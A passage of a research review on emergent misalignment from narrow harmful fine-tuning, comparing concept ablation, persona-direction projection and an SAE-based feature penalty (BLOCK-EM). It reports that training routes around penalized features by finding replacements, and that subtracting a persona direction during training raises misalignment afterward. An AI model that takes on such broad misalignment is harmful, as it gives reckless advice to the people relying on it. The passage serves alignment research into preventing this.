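Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the method most similar to Nadaf's successful projection. They computed candidate directions by comparing a model before and after harmful training, used human judgement to pick the unwanted concepts, and projected those out during a new fine-tune. According to Drake and Eberstadt, this reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in one model and sixfold in another. Nadaf reports that removing the leading directions without human selection also destroyed performance on the intended task. Nadaf also reports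 that adding 100 harmless examples to the training data worked as well as the whole procedure.

Drake and Eberstadt also projected out a persona direction during low-rank training on insecure code. Nadaf reports that misalignment fell from 4.75 to 1.6 percent, compared with 4.4 percent when they projected out a random direction, and that the model still learned the coding task. A model can presumably write insecure code without taking on a reckless character, but avoiding that character may be harder when the task is to give reckless advice.

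But Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, managed to keep even bad advice while preventing most of the broad misalignment. They used an SAE at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B to find 20 features that could cause misalignment when steered one way and reduce it when steered the other. During harmful training, they compared each feature's activation $z_k$ with its value in the original model on the same text. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty was

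$$\lambda \sum_k \max\bigl(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{original}}\bigr)^2$$

with the sign reversed for features that fall. If a feature is at 2 in the original model and training raises it to 5, it adds $9\lambda$ to the loss. If training lowers it to 1, it adds nothing.

Using features chosen from financial training alone, the method reduced broad misalignment by an average of 93 percent across six kinds of harmful data. The narrow bad behaviour fell by only about 4 percent, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that a model can lose most of its broad misalignment and still give narrow bad advice, which Nadaf's experiment could not show.

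Those results come from one pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this, as it should have if those layers had learned to get around the block. The misalignment disappeared when they replaced layer 20's activations with the original model's as each token was generated, even though the later layers kept their new weights. They then searched layer 20 again and found other features that could cause misalignment. Penalizing both sets of features kept misalignment lower for longer.

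So in this case training seems to have replaced the blocked features with others, at the same layer or earlier. In Chen and colleagues' work on persona vectors, optimization got around a penalty on a trait's direction in the same way. Nadaf's projection still worked after a second pass, perhaps because it removed the directions completely instead of penalizing their use. But Nadaf's model also failed to show the narrow behaviour, so it may have learned too little from the harmful data for anything to generalize.

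Pushing a model away from the persona during training can make it more misaligned afterward. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a persona direction while training a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, then stopped subtracting it for the test. Misalignment rose from 24.2 to 49.7 percent, averaged over three training runs, while subtracting random directions of the same size left it at or below the usual level. This is the reverse of preventative steering. If a model starts at 1 along the persona direction and fits the harmful answers best at 5, subtracting 4 during training puts it at −3. Training then has to raise it by 8 to reach 5, so it ends at 9 when the subtraction stops.

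How training changes a model also depends on how much of the network it can modify. On insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt's rank-1 adapter made a 32-billion-parameter model misaligned in 10.4 percent of its answers, a rank-64 adapter did so in 1.3 percent, and full fine-tuning had almost no effect. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced misalignment in about 22 percent of answers. Nadaf used only low-rank adapters on a 14-billion-parameter model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that consistent emergent misalignment was concentrated in Qwen and DeepSeek models with more than 200 billion parameters, and nobody has repeated Nadaf's edits on models of that size.
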